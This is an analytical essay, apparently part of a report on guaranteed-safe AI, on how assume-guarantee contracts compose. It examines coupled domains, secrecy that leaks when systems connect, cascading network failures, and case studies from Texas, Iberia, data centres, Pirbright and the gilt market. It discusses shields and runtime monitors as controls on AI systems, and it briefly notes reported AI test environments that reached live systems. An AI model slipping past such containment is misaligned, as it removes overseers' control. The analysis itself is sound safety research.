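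Separate layers may still be a good design, since different teams can certify them by different methods. The probabilities are harder to obtain. The user layer's guarantee should hold for every authorised request, but a test covers only the requests in its test set. An agent's successive actions also depend on each other, so statistics for independent trials don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with changes in conditions after deployment and the extension to several agents.

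### What is missing for groups of AI agents

Adalat and colleagues could let agents rely on each other because they knew every possible action and its effects, and could put a shield on each agent. Neither condition holds for language-model agents from different companies. ContrAgent can detect that one agent has read data written by another, but Xiao and colleagues call their contracts only a first step toward composition. Joining two such agents would require showing that every message the first may send satisfies the second's assumptions, even when the message is ordinary text.

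Physical interfaces are easier in one respect, because a limiter on the plant's load works whichever AI system runs the plant and whatever messages it receives. The grid's own guarantee is harder to enforce this way, because keeping the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz requires supplying the right amount of power at every moment. A shield that only blocks bad actions helps only if a good action is always available. Before connecting an AI controller to the grid, its owner would therefore have to prove that the generators and reserves can always keep the frequency in range.

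## What escapes when domains interact through channels no contract names?

A composition theorem covers only the influences that its assumptions and interface variables describe. In the example with two coupled domains, deviations must stay within 10, and the contracts assume that outside disturbances are at most 1. With a coupling of c = 0.3, the contracts prove that both deviations stay within 5. They give no bound if a disturbance exceeds 1 or if the domains affect each other in a way the equations leave out.

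### A heat wave in both domains

Suppose a long heat wave raises the disturbance in a domain from 1 to 2.2. If w₁ and w₂ are the largest disturbances in the two domains, the equations give these limits for the deviations:

domain 1: (0.5·w₁ + 0.3·w₂) / 0.16

domain 2: (0.3·w₁ + 0.5·w₂) / 0.16

| Where the heat wave strikes | Domain 1 approaches | Domain 2 approaches | Within 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
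| nowhere | 5 | 5 | yes |
| domain 1 only | 8.75 | 7.25 | yes |
| domain 2 only | 7.25 | 8.75 | yes |
| both domains | 11 | 11 | no |

Each owner can simulate a heat wave in one domain at a time, and the pair passes both tests, but it fails when the heat wave hits both domains. If both deviations start at 5, they exceed 10 after nine minutes.

The separate tests miss this because each one is run with the neighbour in normal weather. The first domain stays within 8.75 only if its neighbour stays within 7.25, and the neighbour can guarantee that only while its own disturbance is at most 1. The theorem still holds, and if both owners had written a disturbance of 2.2 into their contracts, composing them would have given a bound of 11 and revealed the problem before the heat wave.

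### Unlisted channels and shared causes

The heat wave is a shared cause, because it acts on both domains and neither passes it to the other. Cutting the connection would limit the damage here, since two separate domains would each reach only 4.4, but it would not keep the heat out.

An unlisted channel lets one domain affect the other by a route that neither contract mentions. Suppose both domains take cooling water from the same river and each warms it for the other. If this adds 0.15 to the coupling, the real value of c is 0.45, and the deviations can approach 20 even in normal weather. An owner who tests one domain while its neighbour is at its normal state will not notice the extra coupling, because a neighbour with no deviation has no effect through the river.

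Engineers can block a channel or add it to the contracts as an interface variable. Because they can't block the weather, both contracts have to refer to it by the same name, and the safety proof has to cover the case in which it affects both domains at once.

Even a complete list of channels and causes is not enough for some requirements, because no single record of a system's behaviour can show that the system violates them.

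### Secure parts that leak when connected

Suppose a system has a public input, a secret input and a public output. In one run, the public input is 1, the secret is 0 and the output is 0. In another, the public input is still 1, but the secret and the output are both 1. Neither run reveals anything by itself, but a system that can produce both leaks the secret, because its output depends on it. An ordinary guarantee G permits or forbids each run separately. If G permits both runs, the leaking system passes, and if G forbids either one, a harmless system that always gives that run's output fails.

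Daryl McCullough found that two systems can each keep a secret and still reveal it once connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, presents his example. The example uses deducibility security, which requires that someone who sees only the public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

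System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publicly sends the signal "stop", then announces whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent by then was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can follow any of them with a secret message of its own, which restores the earlier parity. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

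The two systems can be connected so that A's secret messages and stop signal go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Every secret message between them then adds one to both counts, and the stop signal ends both counts at the same point. If no secret message arrives from outside, the two announcements agree, so anyone who hears one system announce "odd" and the other "even" knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

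The definition fails to compose because it covers a secret input only in isolation. When the stop signal arrives immediately after a secret input, B cannot compensate. McCullough's alternative, *restrictiveness*, also requires that a secret input not change the part of the system's state that determines its public behaviour. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that restrictive systems form a restrictive whole when connected.

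McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that Abadi and Lamport's theorem cannot help with such definitions because it applies only to requirements that each behaviour meets or fails on its own. He shows that many security properties still hold when systems run side by side or in a chain, but generally fail when the systems are connected with feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) similarly proved that noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, is preserved when systems are connected without feedback. They also found a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it.

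McLean's analysis also undermines the rule for replacing components. Suppose a factory's contract limits its load to 90 MW, and the factory may draw either 80 or 90 MW whether or not it is working on a confidential order, so its load reveals nothing about the order. The owner then installs new controls that draw 90 MW for confidential orders and 80 MW otherwise. The factory now has fewer possible behaviours, so it still meets every limit on the load, but anyone who can read the meter can tell when it is working on a confidential order.

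Limits on load, pressure or temperature concern single behaviours, so the earlier theorems still apply to them. But companies want contracts partly because contracts let them keep their models confidential, and the same contracts cannot express whether a company's secrets stay secret after the domains are connected.

### Contracts that compare behaviours

*Hypercontracts*, by Incer and colleagues, shows how to express such requirements. An ordinary contract consists of sets of behaviours, while a hypercontract consists of sets of components: the environments it allows and the implementations it accepts. Each component is a set of behaviours, so a hypercontract can restrict how a component's behaviours relate to one another. It can therefore specify a mean response time, which depends on many runs.

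Composition and the quotient follow the same pattern as for ordinary contracts. In an example from Incer and colleagues, a system must answer users who are not entitled to the secret data, so its output may depend only on the public input. Two components already exist. One computes the right answer when the secret is zero, and the other does so when it is not. Outside its own case, each may output anything, including the secret. The quotient gives the requirement for a third component. A switch meets it by forwarding the first component's output when the secret is zero and the second's otherwise. The switch reads the secret and does not compute the answer itself, yet the whole system leaks nothing. Composition can therefore create secrecy that the parts lack, as well as destroy secrecy they have.

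The extra expressive power makes hypercontracts harder to compute with. If removing behaviours from a component can never break a requirement, a finite list of the largest acceptable components may be enough to describe that requirement. Composing two lists of ten entries each gives at most 100 entries, but a quotient may need up to 10¹⁰. McCullough's example lies outside this easier class, because removing behaviours can break deducibility security. The general theory covers his example but doesn't provide the finite description that software would need. Hypercontracts provide a correct way to calculate what his pair guarantees, but they would not make the pair secure.

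### Networks that collapse together

The heat-wave example has only two parts. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, study what happens when thousands of parts in one network depend on parts in another. A power station needs a computer to control it, for example, and the computer needs power. Their model makes four main assumptions:

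- the links within each network are random;
- each node depends on exactly one node in the other network, and the reverse;
- a node works only while it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works;
- the networks are so large that chance fluctuations do not matter.

Some nodes fail at random. Their partners in the second network fail too, which cuts other nodes off from that network's main cluster. The damage passes back and forth between the networks until it stops or nothing is left.

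Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and P the fraction still working at the end. For the simplest random networks, the equations reduce to

single network: P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. With two networks, the node and its partner both need such a link, so the term is squared. When P is small, the right-hand side for a single network is about pkP, so a small cluster can sustain itself if pk is above 1, and the network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail. For two networks, squaring makes the right-hand side about pk²P², which is smaller than P when P is small. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the system drops suddenly from a large cluster to none.

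The threshold for two networks is pk ≈ 2.46. With four links per node, an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of the nodes working, while a loss of 39% leaves practically none. A single network that lost 39% would still have about 54% working, and would not collapse completely until it had lost 75%. Highly connected hubs make a single network robust, but they become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub fails if its poorly connected partner does.

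Later work relaxed these assumptions. An overview with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also treats networks that depend on each other only partly. If a fraction q of the nodes in each network needs a partner, and partners fail together in the initial event, the equation becomes

P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))·(1 − q·e^(−kP))

When q is one third or less, the collapse is gradual again, so backup supplies that free two thirds of the nodes from depending on their partners would remove the sudden drop in this model. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) lists other researchers' papers on reinforced nodes and on flows that redistribute after a failure.

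The model's numbers do not apply to real infrastructure, because electric current follows physical laws that the model ignores, and a section of grid cut off from the rest may keep running if it has its own generators. The model also has no unlisted channel, since every dependence is explicit. Its lesson for contracts is that a network can tolerate far more failures when tested alone than when connected to another. Owners could discover this difference by writing and composing contracts that state how many of their nodes keep working after a given loss in the other network.

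### Should engineers certify parts or wholes?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. A reliable valve can still be unsafe, depending on the plant around it. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the specifications can allow a dangerous combination. Leveson therefore starts from the hazards of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and derives constraints for the parts.

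Her argument rules out certifying a component as safe without considering its surroundings. Contracts account for those surroundings because every guarantee depends on an assumption about them, and the quotient derives a part's requirements from those of the whole. But her objection still applies wherever the list of interactions is incomplete.

Rushby similarly writes that most safety properties emerge from the interactions of many components, and that this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft and engines. In 2011 he judged it generally infeasible to guarantee critical properties from separate proofs about components. But aircraft are safe despite containing many interacting systems, and he looks at how engineers achieve this.

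One defense is *partitioning*, which blocks every interaction that the designers have not listed. In older aircraft, each function had its own computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, so engineers have to restore this separation. A faulty component might transmit constantly and drown out the others, so separate devices control when it may transmit. On the processors, a small kernel like the one in the HACMS helicopter protects each program's memory and computing time. A configuration file of many megabytes lists the permitted connections. When engineers add a component, the properties they proved earlier still hold.

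Partitioning does not make the permitted interactions safe. It can force all secret data through a program that removes the sensitive parts, but someone still has to prove that the program removes them. For this work, Rushby recommends searching for missing assumptions early in the design. His example is a pair of identical processors that perform the same calculation, with a checker that raises an alarm if the results differ. He began with no assumptions and had a solver look for ways a wrong result could pass the checker, then added an assumption to exclude each one it found.

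In one of these cases, no processor is faulty, but the device that distributes the input sends a different wrong value to each processor, and both values happen to produce the same result. The problem goes away if the checker also compares the inputs. Testing the design with a simple stand-in calculation, such as adding 1, would have missed this case, because with that calculation different inputs always give different results. The search still covers only the failures that the model allows. Rushby let the distributor and the processors fail but, for simplicity, assumed a perfect checker.

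Bounded domains can have partitions too, such as a current limiter on a cable or a data link that carries only meter readings. These deal with unlisted channels through the cable and the link, but not with the heat wave, or with the river unless someone separates the water supplies. Two plants whose controllers run copies of the same AI model may also make the same mistake at the same time, even if no signal passes between them.

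### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can list or block enough of these influences. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their position paper. He objects that supporters argue proofs are feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue they are urgent by pointing to current and near-future AI systems, many of which work in open domains. He concedes that different supporters often make the two arguments. He also finds it implausible that anyone can produce models that overstate every relevant effect and still allow useful conclusions, and he asks for a demonstration.

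Ammann accepts a narrower scope. She considers the approach suitable for managing grids, supply chains and research processes, but not promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She argues that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the harm that hostile people or AI systems could do. Each application may be narrow, but a general method for producing them could cover many domains.

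This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the last step needs more support. Separate proofs about ten domains do not prove that all ten are safe together until someone has dealt with the influences between them. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does not rule this out, even when some of the domains are open. For example, an auction that rejects any large change in a plant's schedule protects the grid from traders whose behaviour nobody can model. Only the interface has to be closed, and the objection is strongest where the interface carries ordinary text or people move freely across it. The demonstration is still missing for grids and supply chains, which ARIA has since placed behind cybersecurity.

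A contract's guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, and a runtime monitor can check some of them. Hatfield-Dodds, who supports runtime monitoring, also argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless, but that would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions of a complicated system, or simulate its details, well enough for a model to match the physical world exactly. He therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a sequence is dangerous would require simulating a human body at the level of molecules.

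Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. She suggests that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Her reply refutes the claim that safety proofs need exact prediction, but it does not show that the model includes every route to harm. A sequence might do damage without entering cells in the way she describes.

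In the example of the two coupled domains with c = 0.3, the owners can allow for disturbances of up to 2 instead of 1, and both deviations still stay within 10. The extra allowance covers any unlisted influence that adds at most 1 to a domain's disturbance. This includes a hidden coupling of 0.1 through the river, because a neighbour whose deviation is within 10 adds at most 1, but not the hidden coupling of 0.15 or the heat wave. Owners therefore do not have to name every channel, but they need evidence that the combined effect of the unnamed ones stays within the allowance.

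In a reply to a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a safeguard for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board, rather than an automatic method, would judge DNA sequences and approve a list of them, and a tamper-resistant device in front of the machine would block all others. This is partitioning again, and it replaces a hard prediction with a simple check. With several laboratories, the board would also have to consider what someone could make by combining approved products, which no single machine can check.

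Another supporter argues that proofs about each module and each pipe between modules leave room for error only in the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. This is a fair account of what composition achieves, but an unlisted channel is a pipe missing from every model, so it falls into the first gap. When domains have separate owners, each owner's model may be accurate up to the boundary of its domain, but no owner is responsible for the channel beyond it.

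## Can grids, supply chains, laboratories and markets each be closed by contract?

Engineers, buyers and regulators wrote rules for the places where one domain meets another long before anyone proposed proofs for AI controllers. Many of these rules work like assume-guarantee contracts, and accidents show where they fall short. Four questions apply to every domain: what crosses its boundary, which rules already act as contracts, which assumption has failed in practice, and what a better contract would need. The evidence is best for electricity grids, because a major blackout usually leads to a published technical inquiry.

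### Grids: connection rules and reserves

Electricity crosses a grid's boundary at every power station and every customer, and fuel supply and weather affect the grid from outside. The main contract is the *grid code*, the technical rules for anyone who connects a power station or a large load. In a typical code, the operator keeps voltage and frequency within stated bands, and a power station stays connected while they are in those bands. The station must also *ride through* brief faults, staying connected when the voltage dips for a fraction of a second. Each side relies on the other, like the grid and the plant in the earlier example.

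Reserves are another contract. Operators in continental Europe keep enough fast-acting reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation. This assumption is robust because operators don't have to list everything that might cause such a loss. It fails if one event removes more than 3,000 MW, and the reserve doesn't protect against problems other than a shortage of power.

### Texas: gas needed power and power needed gas

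In February 2021, severe cold left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power, some of them for four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes the mandatory reliability standards for North American grids, investigated jointly. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity, nearly half the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand to keep the system in balance. Early on 15 February, its staff had nine minutes to stop the falling frequency from disconnecting another 17,000 MW of generators, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

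Texas had a large-scale version of the loop between the gas network and the power station. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and FERC and NERC attribute 21.5% of the fall in gas production to power outages. Storm damage to power lines caused some of these outages, and ERCOT's emergency cuts caused others. Most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers that such cuts should spare.

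The cold seems to have done most of its damage by hitting both domains directly, rather than through the loop. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, frozen equipment accounted for 44% of generator failures and gas supply for 27%. If power outages at gas facilities caused the same share of gas-related failures as of lost gas production (21.5%), they explain about 0.27 × 0.215, or 6%, of all generator failures. By this crude estimate, protecting every gas facility from the cuts would not have prevented most of the failures.

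Comparing written contracts beforehand would have revealed two gaps. Many gas-fired plants had bought their gas or its transport on non-firm terms, which do not assure delivery when supplies are short, so nobody guaranteed the fuel that the grid's plans relied on. The gas companies relied on power that the grid's emergency plan could cut off.

Comparing contracts would not have revealed the false guarantees. In 81% of the freeze-related failures, the temperature was still above the lowest the unit was designed for. Only inspections or tests could have shown that these units would fail. FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after earlier cold spells, yet 26 generating units in ERCOT's area had no winter plan.

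FERC and NERC recommend shielding critical gas facilities from emergency power cuts. They also want each generator's owner to tell the grid operator what share of the generator's capacity will be dependable in the forecast weather, given its fuel contracts. That figure would supply the missing guarantee, but only as an honest estimate, since an owner who falls short would not have violated the standard. The operator would still need a margin, particularly because cold weather can make many owners' estimates wrong at once. Breaking the loop would take backup generators at gas facilities or fuel stored at power stations.

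### Spain and Portugal: too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected nearly 60 million people, and the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The official panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators across Europe. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes and describes it as Europe's first from excessive voltage.

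Voltage rises when long power lines carry little power. To hold it down, some equipment must absorb *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Several arrangements for doing this were weak:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. With a ratio of 0.2, for example, a plant that cuts its output from 500 to 300 MW reduces its absorption from 100 to 60 units, which pushes the voltage up.
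- Conventional power stations had to follow their reactive-power targets for at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and breaking it had no financial consequence.
- Operators switched on shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of this capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. This left little room before the generators' protective equipment disconnected them.

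The first generators, producing 355 MW, disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. These generators had also been absorbing some reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had tripped.

The three losses add up to 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW that the reserves cover. But the reserve contract protects frequency, and this cascade spread through voltage. The automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop this cascade, because lines that carry less power have higher voltages.

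Comparing contracts could have revealed some of these weaknesses. Like the half-hourly energy limit in the market example, the 75% rule does not apply at every moment, so it cannot justify assuming that voltage control always works. The missing response from wind and solar plants was also known. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had required these plants to be capable of voltage control for many years without using it. The operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

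Such a comparison would not have revealed other weaknesses. Many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements, so the plants did not implement their written contracts. Small generators, including household solar systems, also disconnected as the voltage rose, and the panel had reports of this from only one inverter company.

A better contract would set a time limit for each plant to respond to voltage, widen the margin between the permitted voltage and the disconnection settings, and require a check of those settings. ENTSO-E (2026) considers the necessary technology ready for use. This suggests that better contracts could prevent a repeat of this failure, though the next failure may spread through a different variable.

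### Data centres that disconnect together

Data centres can remove thousands of megawatts of demand from a grid at once, whereas grid operators have traditionally worried about losing generators. On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. The line's protection disconnected it and then automatically tried to restore it from both ends, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault the local voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power.

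NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of this loss to a rule that counts voltage dips. Many data centres switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid.

Each setting made sense for the equipment it protected, but anyone who had both sets of rules could have predicted what happened when they were combined. By NERC's timings, no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counting rule set to five would not have triggered. The line's owner could instead have waited longer between attempts.

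A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, a line failed and its protection worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. It rebalanced generation and load within nine minutes; the limit is 30.

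The second wave resembles the cascade in Spain. A data centre that tolerates the voltage dip may not tolerate the rise that follows when its neighbours disconnect. Tests of one data centre on an otherwise normal grid would miss this. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, adds that the disconnections share a cause. Companies copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of protective devices now react alike.

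Regulators have begun to write the missing contract. ERCOT's *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026) took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. The federal regulator, FERC, ordered NERC in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) to file initial standards by the end of the year. PJM does not expect that first set to include ride-through limits, which should follow in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November 2026.

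The industry disagrees about the pace. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed rapid adoption of the Texas rule and asked for more engineering work with ERCOT first. Savalia supports ride-through requirements but admits that some existing sites cannot meet them. He also asks grid companies to publish how often their lines try to reconnect after a fault. This request is reasonable because a data centre can guarantee to ride through dips only if someone else guarantees their number, depth and duration.

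### Supply chains: contracts that cover one link

Goods, orders and payments cross a company's boundary, and its delivery terms act as assume-guarantee contracts. A supplier guarantees a quantity by a date and assumes that the customer will order in time and pay. Most such agreements also release the supplier after events beyond its control, such as an earthquake. This adds the assumption that no such event will occur, which fails in the disasters when the customer most needs the delivery.

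Inventories cover part of the gap. Ten days' stock of a part lets a factory tolerate an interruption of up to ten days, whatever the cause. It also gives two companies that supply each other the time lag that circular reasoning needs.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 showed the limits of this protection. They stopped production at the Naka factory of Renesas, a leading maker of chips for cars, until June. Suppose such a factory stops for 80 days, and its chips pass through two suppliers before they reach a car maker. If the two suppliers and the car maker each hold ten days' stock, the stocks run out after 30 days and the car maker has no parts for the other 50.

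Buying from two suppliers doesn't help if both use chips from the same factory. Their delivery contracts don't show this shared dependence, because they cover only what each supplier delivers. Toyota responded to the 2011 earthquake in Japan by building a database of its suppliers' own suppliers.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the losses spread. It used records of sales and trading links among Japanese firms to compare those that had trading partners in the disaster area with those that did not. Over the following year, sales growth was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for the affected firms' direct customers and about 3 points lower for their direct suppliers. Firms further along the chain also lost sales. The four hardest-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced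 national economic growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year.

The losses among suppliers are easy to overlook. Holding stock protects a company when a supplier is missing, but not when a customer is. The figures are also averages, so a particular company cannot use them to identify which distant factory could stop its production.

A better contract would have each supplier guarantee a maximum recovery time even if its own suppliers fail. The customer could then compare that time with how long its stock would last. Suppliers would also have to name their critical sources, so that customers can spot a factory that several suppliers depend on. Where companies consider those names confidential, a trusted third party could collect them and report only the overlaps.

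Every supplier has suppliers of its own, and a supply chain can run through countries where no single regulator can demand to know who they are. Even if one link has a sound contract, nobody can prove the whole chain safe while some of its members are unknown.

### Laboratories: the drain at Pirbright

Containment rules cover the air, water, waste, equipment, samples and people that cross a laboratory's boundary. A laboratory that handles dangerous animal viruses keeps its air pressure lower than outside, filters the air it releases and treats its waste. Staff shower on leaving and must stay away from livestock for some days. These rules make a laboratory one of the easiest domains to bound, because walls and filters physically block most channels.

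In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm near Pirbright in southern England. The virus was a laboratory strain that two organisations had been working with at the same Pirbright site. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, had used less than 10 millilitres in each experiment, while the vaccine company Merial had grown batches of about 10,000 litres. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace-safety regulator, investigated and said in its final report that September that a leak from the site's drains was the most likely origin, though it could not establish the route with certainty.

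Merial treated its waste water with acid before it entered the drain, which reduced the live virus but did not reliably destroy all of it. The institute ran a treatment plant at the other end of the drain to destroy the rest. The pipes between the two were old, with cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. After heavy rain, contaminated water probably reached the surrounding soil, and construction vehicles then carried the soil past the farm. The institute, Merial and the government department that funded and licensed the work had known for years that the drains needed attention, but had not agreed who should pay.

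In contract terms, Merial's treatment was adequate on the assumption that everything it discharged would reach the final plant. The final plant could guarantee to destroy only the virus that reached it. The pipe between them was also a component, but nobody had given a guarantee for it. The quotient operation would have supplied the missing guarantee that everything entering the pipe must leave it at the final plant. Someone would then have had to take responsibility for that guarantee, pay for it and test the pipe.

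The contract would also have needed to limit the amount of virus, because a leak that hardly matters when a few millilitres enter the drain can be serious at a million times that volume. According to the government's 2008 review, led by Iain Anderson, the outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million.

A written contract could therefore have exposed the problem before the outbreak, but someone would still have had to repair the pipe, and the dispute over costs suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Containment can fail in software for similar reasons. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that test environments they had believed to be isolated had reached live systems.

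### Markets: when every fund sells at once

Orders, prices, collateral and news cross the boundary of a market. Margin rules act as contracts between lenders and borrowers. A borrower deposits collateral and adds more when prices move against its position, which protects the lender as long as the borrower can raise cash quickly enough. Trading halts limit how fast prices can fall. American stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again if it falls 13%, and close for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

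In September 2022, margin calls nearly caused a collapse in the market for gilts, which are British government bonds. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed money to buy gilts, so that the schemes' assets would rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owed. When the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, gilt prices fell sharply. Lenders demanded more collateral, and funds sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices further.

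An invented example shows why each fund could look safe. A fund holds £300 million of gilts, financed with £100 million of capital and £200 million of borrowing, and its rules cap its holdings at three times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, its gilts are worth £297 million and its capital is £97 million. It may now hold only £291 million, so it sells £6 million. A sale of that size barely affects the price, and testing this fund alone would reveal no problem.

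With a hundred identical funds, a fall of 1% leads to sales of £600 million. The outcome then depends on how strongly sales move the price:

| Fall in price for every £100 million sold | Further fall after an initial fall of 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.3% | the falls shrink and add up to about 1.4% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | each fall is larger than the one before |

This is the small-gain condition again. A fall in price comes back multiplied by 0.3 in the calm market and by 1.2 in the strained one. The rules and the funds are the same in both rows, and only the number of willing buyers differs.

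In October 2022, Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that funds would probably have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, when average trading had recently been about £12 billion a day. The Bank stepped in on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion of gilts over the following weeks.

Each fund had assumed it could sell, which was true as long as the others did not need to. This is the same error as connecting two cold stores to a grid that has room for one. A regulator with every fund's holdings and borrowing limits could have added up the forced sales and compared the total with normal trading. A contract could then have capped that total, or required each fund to hold enough collateral to avoid selling. The Bank chose the second option in March 2023, when its Financial Policy Committee recommended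 that these funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

Up to that limit, the rule breaks the loop because falling prices no longer force anyone to sell, but a larger shock restarts it. Nobody could have used a contract to predict the size of the 2022 shock, and the limit of 2.5 points is a judgement about how much protection is worth paying for.

### When people adapt to the rule

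Traders, unlike pipes, change their behaviour in response to a contract written about them. In January 2016, the Chinese stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute trading halt if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

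Investors who feared that a halt would trap them sold before it came, and as the index's fall approached 5%, their selling pushed it over the limit. The two limits were also so close that the first halt gave everyone a reason to sell before the second. The Chinese regulator acknowledged this magnet effect, although investors were already nervous and the market might have fallen anyway.

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A regulator can measure how people behaved under the old rule and use that to calculate what a new rule would do. But people may change their behavior once the new rule is in force, and there are no data yet on how they behave under it. The calculation can therefore be wrong even if the model fits past data perfectly.

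This also limits the rule that a component with a stricter contract is a safe replacement, because people in its environment may read the new contract and change their plans.

Power grids have this problem too. According to Savalia, NERC's draft criteria for data centres apply from a connected load of 20 MW at a single point. A developer could avoid the criteria by building several 19 MW connections, which could still all disconnect together. In Spain, power stations had little financial reason to follow their reactive-power targets closely, and some did not.

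Hard limits, such as the auction's cap on changes in the scheduled load or a limiter on a cable, remove the need to predict people's behavior. But they also block some harmless trades, and they protect only the variable they control, so an auction rule that keeps a grid stable does not guarantee that the traders will avoid bankruptcy.

### Which failures could a written contract have caught?

Someone who compared the parties' rules beforehand could have found the data centres' counting rule, the non-firm gas supplies, the gas facilities without protection from power cuts, and the pipe at Pirbright without a guarantee. Foreseeing the forced sales of gilts also required adding up the obligations of all the funds. This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because an engineer who compares thousands of settings does not know which pair will matter, but each conflict was present in facts that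 somebody already had.

Comparing contracts would have missed the power stations that failed above their design temperature and the Spanish generators whose protection settings differed from the requirements. Catching such faults requires proof or testing that a component meets its contract. Unknown shared suppliers and unforeseen reactions by traders are harder to catch because there is no accurate document to compare.

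Finding a conflict does not resolve it. NERC published its review of the 2024 data-centre event in January 2025, and eighteen months later more than twice as much load disconnected in Virginia.

On this evidence, laboratories are the easiest to close, because physical barriers can block most channels. Grids come next, since their owners know the interface variables and can measure them. A supply chain can be closed only as far as its members are known. A market can be closed at its connections to other domains by limiting what any trade can do, but it will remain hard to prove anything about the behaviour inside it.

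| Domain and case | What crosses the boundary | Rules that act as contracts | Assumption that failed | What a better contract needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: Texas, 2021 | gas, power, cold weather | fuel contracts, lists of critical customers | gas and power keep arriving, and plants run down to their design temperature | protected power for gas facilities, tested winter equipment, an independent source of fuel or power |
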